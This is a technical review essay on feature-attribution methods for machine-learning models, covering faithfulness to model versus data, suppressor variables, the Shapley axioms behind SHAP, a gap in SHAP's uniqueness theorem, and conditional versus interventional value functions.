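# Axioms and desiderata for feature-attribution methods: SHAP, PatternNet and faithfulness to model and data

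## What feature attribution is, and what it can be faithful to

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score, which should measure how much that input contributed to the prediction. Engineers use these scores to debug models, scientists use them to look for new associations in data, and a regulator might use them to check whether a hiring model relies on sex or race.

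Feature-attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods rank the features identically. Nobody can settle these disagreements by checking the correct scores, because nobody has them for a real model and dataset. Researchers have instead proposed standards that a good method should meet. Some are axioms, from which theorems follow, and others are small worked cases or experiments. Much of the argument over these standards is about whether the scores should be faithful to the model or to the data.

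### Models, weights and gradients

Here, a model is a function f that turns a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd) into an output. Each number is a feature, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. The output should match a target, y. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Age and existing illnesses are features, and death is the target. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the known targets (the labels) on a set of examples.

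In a linear model, those inner numbers are one weight per feature, plus a constant: f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + b. The output changes by wi when feature i goes up by one. A deep neural network stacks many weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step in between. The usual step is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In a deep network, each feature passes through many layers of weights, so it has no single weight of its own. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of a linear model equals its weights at every input, while that of a deep network differs from one input to the next.

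*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of input feature xi to the prediction relative to a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. The paper includes a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

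This definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means. Requiring the scores to add up to the prediction isn't enough to determine them, because that gives only one equation with d unknowns, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. If two features produce an output of 1, the scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) all add up correctly. Every method therefore involves some further choice of its own.

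### The methods that recur

Seven methods come up again and again in the literature on standards.

- The gradient method uses ∂f/∂xi itself as the score of feature i. On images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the value of the feature: xi · ∂f/∂xi.
- Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved: (xi − x′i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.
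- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network, but at each ReLU it sets to zero every entry that was negative on the way forward or is negative on the way back. Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where they note that the result is not a true gradient.
- GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose channels are coarse maps of where certain patterns occur. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part.
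- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer. Fixed rules split each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, until the whole score has reached the inputs.
- LIME treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, sample variations of the input, run the model on them, and fit a small linear model to the results, with nearby variations counting for more. The coefficients of the small model are the scores.

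Guided Backpropagation and LRP are modified backpropagation methods, which send a score back through the network using rules other than the plain gradient. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a formula from cooperative game theory. PatternNet estimates from data which part of the input carries information about the output.

### A feature that helps without being informative

A model with two features is enough to show why it's hard to say what a correct score would be. Let the target y and a noise term e be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

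x1 = y + e,  x2 = e,  f(x) = x1 − x2.

The noise cancels, so f recovers y exactly. In the case to explain, y = 1 and e = 2, so x = (3, 2) and f(x) = 1.

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where x1 and x2 are two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the signal, so the best linear classifier puts equally strong weights on both. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where the brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

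There is a good case that x2 matters to the prediction. Its weight is as large as x1's, and with x1 fixed at 3, moving x2 from 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3. Without x2, the best available guess at y is x1/2, and the mean squared error rises from zero to one half, which is half the variance of y.

There is also a good case that it doesn't, because x2 alone doesn't help predict y. The best guess from x2 is 0 whatever its value, which is no better than guessing with no data. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that has no relation to the target but improves prediction by helping to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age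 could easily conclude that the disease mainly affects older people.

Although the formula uses x2, the output is statistically independent of x2, because f(x) equals y and y is independent of x2. If the heartbeat had been absent (e = 0), both channels would have changed, giving x = (1, 0), and the output would still be 1. So whether the output "would have changed if x2 had been different" depends on whether x1 stays fixed or changes with x2. Haufe and colleagues make this point with a version of the example that differs only in a sign, and they think it casts doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". This matters in practice because a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting a link between that attribute and work performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from some other feature.

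### Faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful to the model if its scores correctly describe how the output of f depends on its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early version of this idea, "local fidelity", which requires an explanation to match how the model behaves near the input being explained. They conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. By this standard, x2 seems like it should get a nonzero score, because f depends on it.

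Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, object that faithfulness is not a well-defined concept and that researchers often define it by whatever algorithm they use to measure it. The most common definition is that removing an important feature should make the model's predictions worse, meaning further from the target. This test therefore depends on the data, even though people use it to check faithfulness to the model.

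### Three meanings of faithfulness to the data

"Faithful to the data" is even more ambiguous, because three groups of researchers have used it, or a similar phrase, for three different properties.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues call an attribution true to the data if it respects the correlations among the features. Many methods change some features and observe the output, which can produce inputs that hardly ever occur. In the two-feature example, keeping x1 = 3 and setting x2 to −2 implies y = 5, five standard deviations from the mean. An attribution that is true to the data in this sense considers only how the model behaves on realistic combinations. As a side effect, credit spreads among correlated features, and some of it can go to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues think this suits a biologist searching for the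 genes behind a drug response, who cares little about any particular model, while a rejected loan applicant needs scores that are true to the bank's model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still draws the distinction in the same terms.

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors want importance scores to reflect a feature's association with the target, y. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on y, a requirement the 2026 paper names the statistical association property. In the example, this means x2 must get a score of zero. A method that only has to respect correlations could still give x2 some credit, because x2 is correlated with x1. The property is also quite weak. It doesn't require features that depend on y to count as important, so a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy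 it, and it doesn't involve the model f. The 2026 paper therefore calls it necessary but not sufficient.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) judge an explanation by whether it depends on the training labels. Their label test trains a second copy of the model on shuffled labels and compares the two sets of explanations. In the two-feature example, shuffling the values of y and retraining the linear model on plenty of data would bring both weights close to zero, instead of 1 and −1. A faithful method should produce different explanations for the two models. But the weight on x2 also changes, so a method can pass this test, and be faithful to the data in that sense, while still giving x2 a score that Haufe and colleagues would count as an error.

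### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof that a method satisfies an axiom covers every model and every input, so, as Sarpong and Commey stress, no new dataset can overturn it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because experiments kept giving ambiguous results. If altering the highest-scoring pixels hardly changes the output, the fault may lie with the attribution method or with the model. If the output drops sharply, that may only be because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. The weakness of a proof is the choice of axioms. Wang and colleagues grant that the usual ones may not be enough to guarantee a useful explanation, and Haufe and colleagues regard them as sanity checks that do not test correctness.

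In a solvable case, the researcher writes down how the data arise, derives the best model by algebra, and then derives the scores that a method gives. One such case is enough to refute a general claim about a method, but a method that works on a linear model with two features may still fail in a deep network. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PatternNet, argues that the linear case matters anyway because linear models are simple neural networks, and a method for networks with millions of parameters should at least get those right. That seems reasonable, but it assumes agreement on what "right" means for a linear model, and the dispute over x2 shows that there is none.

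Benchmarks with known answers apply the same approach to models that are too complicated to analyze with algebra. Researchers choose which features carry information about the target, generate data accordingly, train models on it, and measure how well the scores pick those features out. A benchmark can show how often and how badly a method fails, but only on the kind of data its designers thought of. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes one that includes suppressors by design, and acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

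A randomization experiment can test an explanation method even when nobody knows the correct explanation. The researcher randomizes either the learned weights or the link between inputs and labels, both of which the explanation ought to depend on, and checks whether the scores change. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same, they didn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses, which is enough reason to reject the method for any task that depends on this relation. A change in the scores is much weaker evidence in a method's favour, because the scores could have been wrong in different ways before and after the randomization.

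## The Shapley axioms and the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP

SHAP scores features with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for a problem in cooperative game theory. The problem is how to fairly divide a sum that several players earn together, given what each coalition (any subset of the players) would have earned by itself. Shapley set out a few conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that exactly one rule meets them. The paper that introduced SHAP applies this result to machine learning, treating features as the players and the prediction as the sum they earn, and concludes that only one method of SHAP's type has three desirable properties. That conclusion is false as stated, but adding one condition makes it true.

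### Shapley's rule and his axioms

A game is a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S of players. When the players are features, v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known, and v is called the value function. Suppose a model outputs 20 with no features known, 50 with only feature 1 known, 30 with only feature 2 known, and 80 with both known. An attribution has to divide the 60-point increase from 20 to 80 between the two features.

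If feature 1 becomes known first, it raises the output from 20 to 50 and earns 30. Feature 2 then raises it from 50 to 80 and also earns 30. In the opposite order, feature 2 earns 10 and feature 1 earns 50. Shapley's rule takes the average over both orders, which is 40 for feature 1 and 20 for feature 2. For n features, the score of feature i is

φi(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

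where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the axioms in their usual modern form:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features. For a prediction, this is completeness.
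- Symmetry: if adding i and adding j always have the same effect, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then i and j get the same score.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of their scores. If a model averages two others, its scores are the averages of theirs.
- Null player: a feature whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets a score of zero.

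Shapley used three axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives in their original form. The first uses the idea of a carrier, a coalition T whose outsiders add nothing to any coalition, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S. It requires that the members of a carrier together receive exactly v(T). Since T plus any outsider is also a carrier with the same worth, the outsider must get nothing, so this one axiom covers both efficiency and the null player.

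A rule built from marginal contributions doesn't automatically satisfy these conditions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a wider family, the probabilistic values, which give each player a weighted average of its marginal contributions, with weights chosen by the designer. They all satisfy linearity and the null-player axiom, but in general they satisfy neither efficiency nor symmetry.

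### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof breaks a game into unanimity games, which are simple enough that the axioms determine each player's payoff. The unanimity game on a group R of players assigns 1 to any coalition that includes all of R and 0 to every other coalition.

Three of the axioms determine the scores in such a game, even if we multiply its payoffs by a constant c. Players outside R contribute nothing, so they get zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to c, so each member of R gets c/|R|.

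Any game in which the empty coalition has value zero is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its own constant. A coalition's constant is its value minus the constants of all its smaller subgroups, so one computes the constants from the smallest coalitions up. In the example, subtracting the starting output of 20 leaves 30 for feature 1 alone, 10 for feature 2 alone and 60 for both. The constants for the single features are therefore 30 and 10. The constant for the pair is 60 − 30 − 10 = 20, a surplus that appears only when both features are known. By linearity, a feature's score in the full game is the sum of its scores in the pieces, so feature 1 gets 30 + 20/2 = 40 and feature 2 gets 10 + 20/2 = 20, as before. Since every game has exactly one such decomposition, at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and one can easily check that Shapley's formula does.

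In this decomposition, the three axioms other than symmetry already give 30 points to feature 1 and 10 points to feature 2. Symmetry is needed only to split the remaining 20 equally.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a single game v even if they are imposed only on the subgames of v (the games that remain when only some of the players take part) and on the games built from those by adding and subtracting. Someone who wants to explain one particular model therefore doesn't have to impose the axioms on every conceivable game, most of which are of no interest.

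SHAP relies on a different proof, from Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985. Linearity is the least obvious of the four axioms as a requirement for explanations. Young replaced it and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, the player's score is also at least as large in v as in w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

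Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, means that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both. In a game that is worth zero to every coalition, symmetry makes all the scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to zero, so each score is zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as a player in this zero game, and so must also get zero. Young then writes a general game as a fully symmetric game minus a number of weighted unanimity games, each defined by a group R of players, and uses induction on that number. If a player is outside one of the groups, deleting that group's term doesn't change the player's marginal contributions, and the scores in the remaining game are already known from the induction. The players who belong to every group are interchangeable, so by symmetry they share the rest equally.

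### SHAP and its three properties

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right. Their explanation model has the form

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1z′1 + ... + φMz′M,

where z′i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. These M features may be simplified ones, such as patches of an image instead of pixels. A mapping hx turns each pattern of ones and zeros back into an input that the original model f can process. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method, and they count six existing methods as members.

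LIME qualifies because the small linear model it fits already has this form. On images, it replaces an absent patch with an average of its neighbours. DeepLIFT compares a neural network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference in output back to the features. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference, so setting φ0 = f(r) gives the required form, with "absent" meaning "at its reference value". LRP also qualifies because it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero, as the DeepLIFT paper had already pointed out. The remaining three methods were earlier applications of Shapley's formula to models. One of them, Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every subset of the features.

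Any list of scores can serve as the coefficients φ1, ..., φM, so belonging to this class is a weak requirement. Three properties restrict the scores. We write fx(z′) for the output f(hx(z′)).

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ0 + Σ φix′i, where x′ is the pattern of features present in the input to explain. This is completeness again, with φ0 as the baseline output.
- Missingness: if x′i = 0, then φi = 0. A feature that is already absent from the input gets no credit.
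- Consistency: take two models f and f′. If switching feature i on raises the output of f′ by at least as much as it raises the output of f, whatever the other features are, then the score of i for f′ must be at least its score for f.

Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity in other notation. Missingness is much weaker than the null-player axiom it resembles, because it does not constrain the attribution of a feature that is present but has no effect. Lundberg and Lee say they need it to adapt the game-theoretic proofs to their class of methods, and all six methods satisfy it.

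In Theorem 1, Lundberg and Lee state that only one explanation model satisfies all three properties, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values of fx. They give no separate proof in the main text. They cite Young for the uniqueness of the Shapley value and argue in the supplement that his remaining axiom, symmetry, is redundant in this setting. SHAP values are the Shapley values for one particular fx, the model's average output given the known features. Lundberg and Lee conclude from the theorem that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

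### The Shapley kernel

Shapley's formula requires the output for every coalition, and 30 features already have more than a billion coalitions. Lundberg and Lee found a cheaper route through LIME. LIME finds its coefficients by minimizing the weighted squared error of its linear fit over many patterns z′, plus a penalty for complexity. Its designers picked the weights heuristically, and the resulting coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Theorem 2 in the SHAP paper gives weights for which they are. The penalty must be zero, and a pattern with |z′| of the M features present must have the weight

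π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of patterns of that size.

This weighting is the Shapley kernel. With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each coalition of two has a weight of 0.125. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the most weight because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone or when most other features are already present. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which gives them infinite weight. This forces an exact fit at those two points, so φ0 equals the baseline output, and φ0 plus the feature scores equals the model's output.

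In the two-feature example, both middle coalitions have the same weight. The regression therefore minimizes (30 − φ1)² + (10 − φ2)² over scores that add up to 60. The individual effects of 30 and 10 fall short of 60 by 20 points, and least squares splits the shortfall evenly because the weights are equal, which gives scores of 40 and 20. The proof by unanimity games used symmetry to get the same even split.

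The practical version, Kernel SHAP, runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than direct sampling of Shapley's formula to reach similar accuracy, and LIME's scores could differ a lot from the SHAP values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for trees that needs no sampling. Its running time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of exponentially in the number of features, and it took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features.

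Some approximations of Shapley values do not satisfy the axioms. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks introduced in the 2017 paper, applies Shapley's formula to each small component of the network and multiplies the results together. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) objects that its scores depend on how the network arranges a calculation. Suppose a network computes the product of three features, each equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. If it computes (x1 · x2) · x3, the outer multiplication assigns half the credit to x3 and the inner one splits the other half equally, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x1 · (x2 · x3), they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The function is the same in both cases, and its Shapley values are 1/3 each.

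### Two trees that breach consistency

Of the three properties, popular methods for tree models violated consistency. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two small decision trees that predict a risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 20 for model A and 25 for model B. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with both symptoms.

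A cough matters more in model B. If nothing else is known, learning about the cough raises the average output by 20 points in model A and 25 in model B. If the fever is already known, the increase is 40 points in model A and 45 in model B. A consistent method can't give cough a lower score in B than in A.

The Saabas method was the only tree-specific method for explaining single predictions that Lundberg and colleagues knew of at the time. It follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature that the tree tests at that point. Model A tests fever first, which moves the average from 20 to 40, and then cough, which moves it from 40 to 80. Model B tests cough first, because it has become the more important symptom, and the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90. Cough's credit therefore falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B, despite its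 greater importance.

| Method | Cough, model A | Cough, model B | Fever, model A | Fever, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

Under Saabas, cough's attribution falls by 15 points as its effect grows, and ends up below fever's. Gain (the total error reduction at a feature's splits) and the number of splits, two standard measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset, also rank cough below fever in model B. This is a serious fault because people use these methods to compare features, and the example is a good argument for requiring consistency.

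The Saabas method is inconsistent because the structure of the tree sets the order in which features are credited, and that order changes between models A and B. Lundberg and colleagues blame the use of a single ordering, which is not quite right, because a single ordering gives consistent results if it is the same in every tree. If fever is always credited first, cough gets 40 in model A and 45 in model B, as consistency requires. If cough is always credited first, it gets 20 and then 25, which is also consistent.

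### The missing symmetry condition

A fixed order is therefore enough for consistency, and this undermines Theorem 1. In the first example, always crediting feature 1 before feature 2 gives the scores 30 and 30, where Shapley's rule gives 40 and 20. The fixed-order rule also meets all three SHAP properties, so the properties can't single out the Shapley value. The fixed-order scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline because each step starts where the previous one ended. Features that are absent from the input get zero by definition. Each feature's score is one of its own marginal contributions, so if none of those contributions falls, the score doesn't fall either.

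*The many Shapley values for model explanation* published this correction in 2019, using the product of three features as a counterexample. When all three equal 1, adding the features in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one, since the product stays at 0 until that feature is added. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves the point in full and finds the error in the original argument. Just before Equation 9 of their supplement, Lundberg and Lee swap the roles of two features and infer the result from consistency, but that step already assumes symmetry.

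Without symmetry, the three properties allow more than the fixed-order rule. They don't even guarantee the dummy property, that a feature on which the model doesn't depend scores zero. Suppose a rule starts from the Shapley values and, whenever every feature is present, adds 10 points to the first feature's score and subtracts 10 from the second's. The total is unchanged, so local accuracy holds. Consistency holds because each score still responds to a change of model in the same way, and missingness holds because it applies only to missing features. But for a model that outputs the same number for every input, this rule gives the two features scores of 10 and −10. Young's proof uses symmetry to exclude such rules at the first step, which shows that every player gets zero in a game where every coalition is worth zero.

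Van Batenburg shows that no method can satisfy local accuracy, missingness and symmetry together if symmetry also covers absent features. A present feature may have the same effect as an absent one, whose score must be zero, and symmetry would then force the present feature's score to zero too. The thesis therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to present features, and proves that local accuracy, missingness and these two restricted conditions determine the Shapley value.

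It also corrects the formula in Theorem 1, which pairs each marginal contribution with the wrong weight. In a case with three features, one of them absent, the printed formula gives two scores of 1/2, but the scores should total 2. This looks like a notation error, since the same paper prints the formula correctly a page earlier, in its account of Shapley regression values.

The uncorrected claim still appears in later papers. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) lists efficiency, monotonicity and missingness as sufficient and treats symmetry as an extra property. It defines missingness more strongly, as the null-player axiom, but the fixed-order rule satisfies that too. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, a study of models that answer questions about videos, cite the three-property version a few paragraphs after correctly listing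 Shapley's four axioms. The error doesn't change the computed scores, because SHAP uses the symmetric formula anyway. But it does affect the claim that every other method must violate local accuracy or consistency, which was the main theoretical argument for preferring SHAP.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Leaving out the symmetry condition matters because some researchers, such as Frye and colleagues, do want an asymmetric rule. They consider two features that carry the same information about the prediction, for instance because one determines the other. Symmetry forces an equal split of the credit between them. But if the first feature causes the second, a user may reasonably prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

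Asymmetric Shapley values still add features one at a time, but the user chooses how much weight each order gets. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives the fixed-order rule. Allowing only orders in which known causes come before their effects favours root causes, while reversing those orders favours immediate causes. Partial causal knowledge is enough, since features without a known causal relation can come in any order.

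Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and averaged the scores over the dataset so that each one measured a feature's share of the model's accuracy. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. This is because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and gets the credit for this if it comes first. Both sets of scores are complete and describe the same network, but someone checking it for sex discrimination could get opposite impressions from them.

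Frye and colleagues state that asymmetric Shapley values are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. The claim also requires that a feature which never lowers the output doesn't get a negative score. Without this condition, a rule could give feature 1 in the running example twice the joint surplus of 20 and subtract the extra 20 from feature 2's score. The resulting scores of 70 and −10 satisfy all three axioms, but no weighting of the two orders produces them. Game theorists had studied such rules long before. *Value theory without symmetry* calls them quasi-values and describes players who arrive at random times, each of whom receives their expected contribution to those already there.

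If consistency replaces linearity, as in SHAP, it is harder to say which rules remain. In 1999, Khmelnitskaya published a theorem that only weighted averages over orders satisfy efficiency, monotonicity, the null-player axiom and dependence on a player's own marginal contributions. Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew the theorem in *Erratum to: "Marginalist and efficient values for TU games"* because an example in the original paper turned out to be a counterexample.

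The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric values from a full or partial causal ordering that the user supplies. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* draws the general lesson that the credit for a new piece of information depends on what one already knew, and that averaging over all orders is one way of dealing with this. A user who knows something about the order has a reason to do otherwise, and the theorem's uniqueness result then no longer holds.

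### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee also defended SHAP with experiments on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They explicitly assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand it.

In the first study, 30 people learned about a sickness score that is 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. They then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. In the second, 52 people read about three men who earned money based on the best score among them in a quiz. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5. Shapley's formula gives each symptom 1 point in the first case and gives the men $3, $2 and $0 in the second. Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer in each group as the human explanation and report that it agreed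 much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

Lundberg and colleagues ran a third study with the tree of model A. They told 34 participants that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. Fewer participants gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

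These are small studies of very simple functions, and two of the three barely test Shapley's formula. Fever and cough play identical roles in both medical tasks, so any method that treats identical features alike and distributes the whole amount would give the answer most people gave. Those answers mostly confirmed symmetry, the condition left out of the theorem as redundant. The quiz was the only task with unequal players.

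The participants' answers may also reflect their sense of a fair share, since all three tasks asked them to divide credit, and in the quiz the credit was money. The answers are a reason to think SHAP's scores won't seem odd to users, but they are little evidence that the scores describe a large network correctly, because the participants knew the whole function and didn't need an explanation to understand it. The participants also weren't told that one feature causes another, which is the situation where Frye and colleagues would expect an equal split to lose its appeal.

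### What the theorem takes as given

Even with symmetry restored, the theorem takes the value function as given. The scores of 40 and 20 came from four outputs, 20, 50, 30 and 80. Most models can't produce the 50 or the 30, because they need a value for every feature. A designer has to decide what it means for only feature 1 to be known. If a different decision made the output for that case 40 instead of 50, Shapley's formula would give scores of 35 and 25, which would also satisfy every axiom.

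Lundberg and Lee state their uniqueness result for a given mapping hx, and Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. This choice even affects which features get a score of zero under the null-player axiom. The axiom applies to features that never change v, and whether a feature that the model ignores can still change v depends on how the designer fills in the missing features.

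## How SHAP leaves a feature out, and whether it then describes the model or the data

Designers usually fill in the missing features in one of three ways, and each gives a different value function. In the formulas below, S is the set of known features, R is the rest, and capital letters stand for random draws from the data.

- The single-baseline value function, v(S) = f(xS, x′R), gives the missing features their values in a baseline x′.
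- The interventional value function, v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)], draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the model's outputs.
- The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS], also averages outputs, but draws the missing features only from cases that match the known values.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is 195 cm tall. The interventional average includes weights typical of much shorter people, such as 50 kg, while the conditional average includes only the weights of people who are 195 cm tall. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Many papers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the interventional one "marginal" or "off-manifold". The manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie.

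### Defined one way, computed another

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. This function is hard to compute because it requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones, so they offer two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional average becomes E[f(xS, XR)], which is the interventional value function. If the model is also linear, the average can move inside the function, which gives f(xS, E[XR]), the single-baseline value function with the average input as the baseline.

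Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists it as a method that is defined by conditional values but estimates interventional ones. Features in real datasets are rarely independent, so the difference matters.

The interventional version has two forms. One takes all the missing features from the same row of the data, which preserves the correlations among them, and the other draws each missing feature separately. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi show that even the total to divide among the features can differ between the two forms. Let f = x1 · x2, where both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5 if the features come from the same row and 0.25 if they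 are drawn separately, so the attributions for a prediction of 1 sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

### An unused feature that gets a score

Let f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and take the input x = (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
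| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. There, interventional SHAP draws x1 from all the data, where it averages 0, while conditional SHAP uses only cases with x2 = 1, where x1 averages 0.8. Averaged over both orders of adding the features, the interventional scores are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for x1 and (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for x2. The conditional scores are (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for x1 and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 for x2.

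Conditional SHAP therefore breaks the dummy property, which is a condition on the model f, but still satisfies Shapley's null-player axiom, which is a condition on the game v. In the conditional game, x2 isn't a null player because it raises v from 0 to 0.8 when it is added first. The scores 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy all of Shapley's axioms for that game.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a starker version, where both features are binary and always equal. For the input (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives the unused feature a score of 1/4, the same score as the feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that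 axioms for explanations should be conditions on f, because Shapley's axioms have no natural interpretation for a game built from conditional averages.

They also claim that conditional SHAP fails linearity, but this depends on which features count as players. Their example adds a model that uses only y to a model that uses only x. Each model has one feature to credit, while the sum has two. If both features count as players in all three models, linearity holds, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

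### The case for intervening on the model

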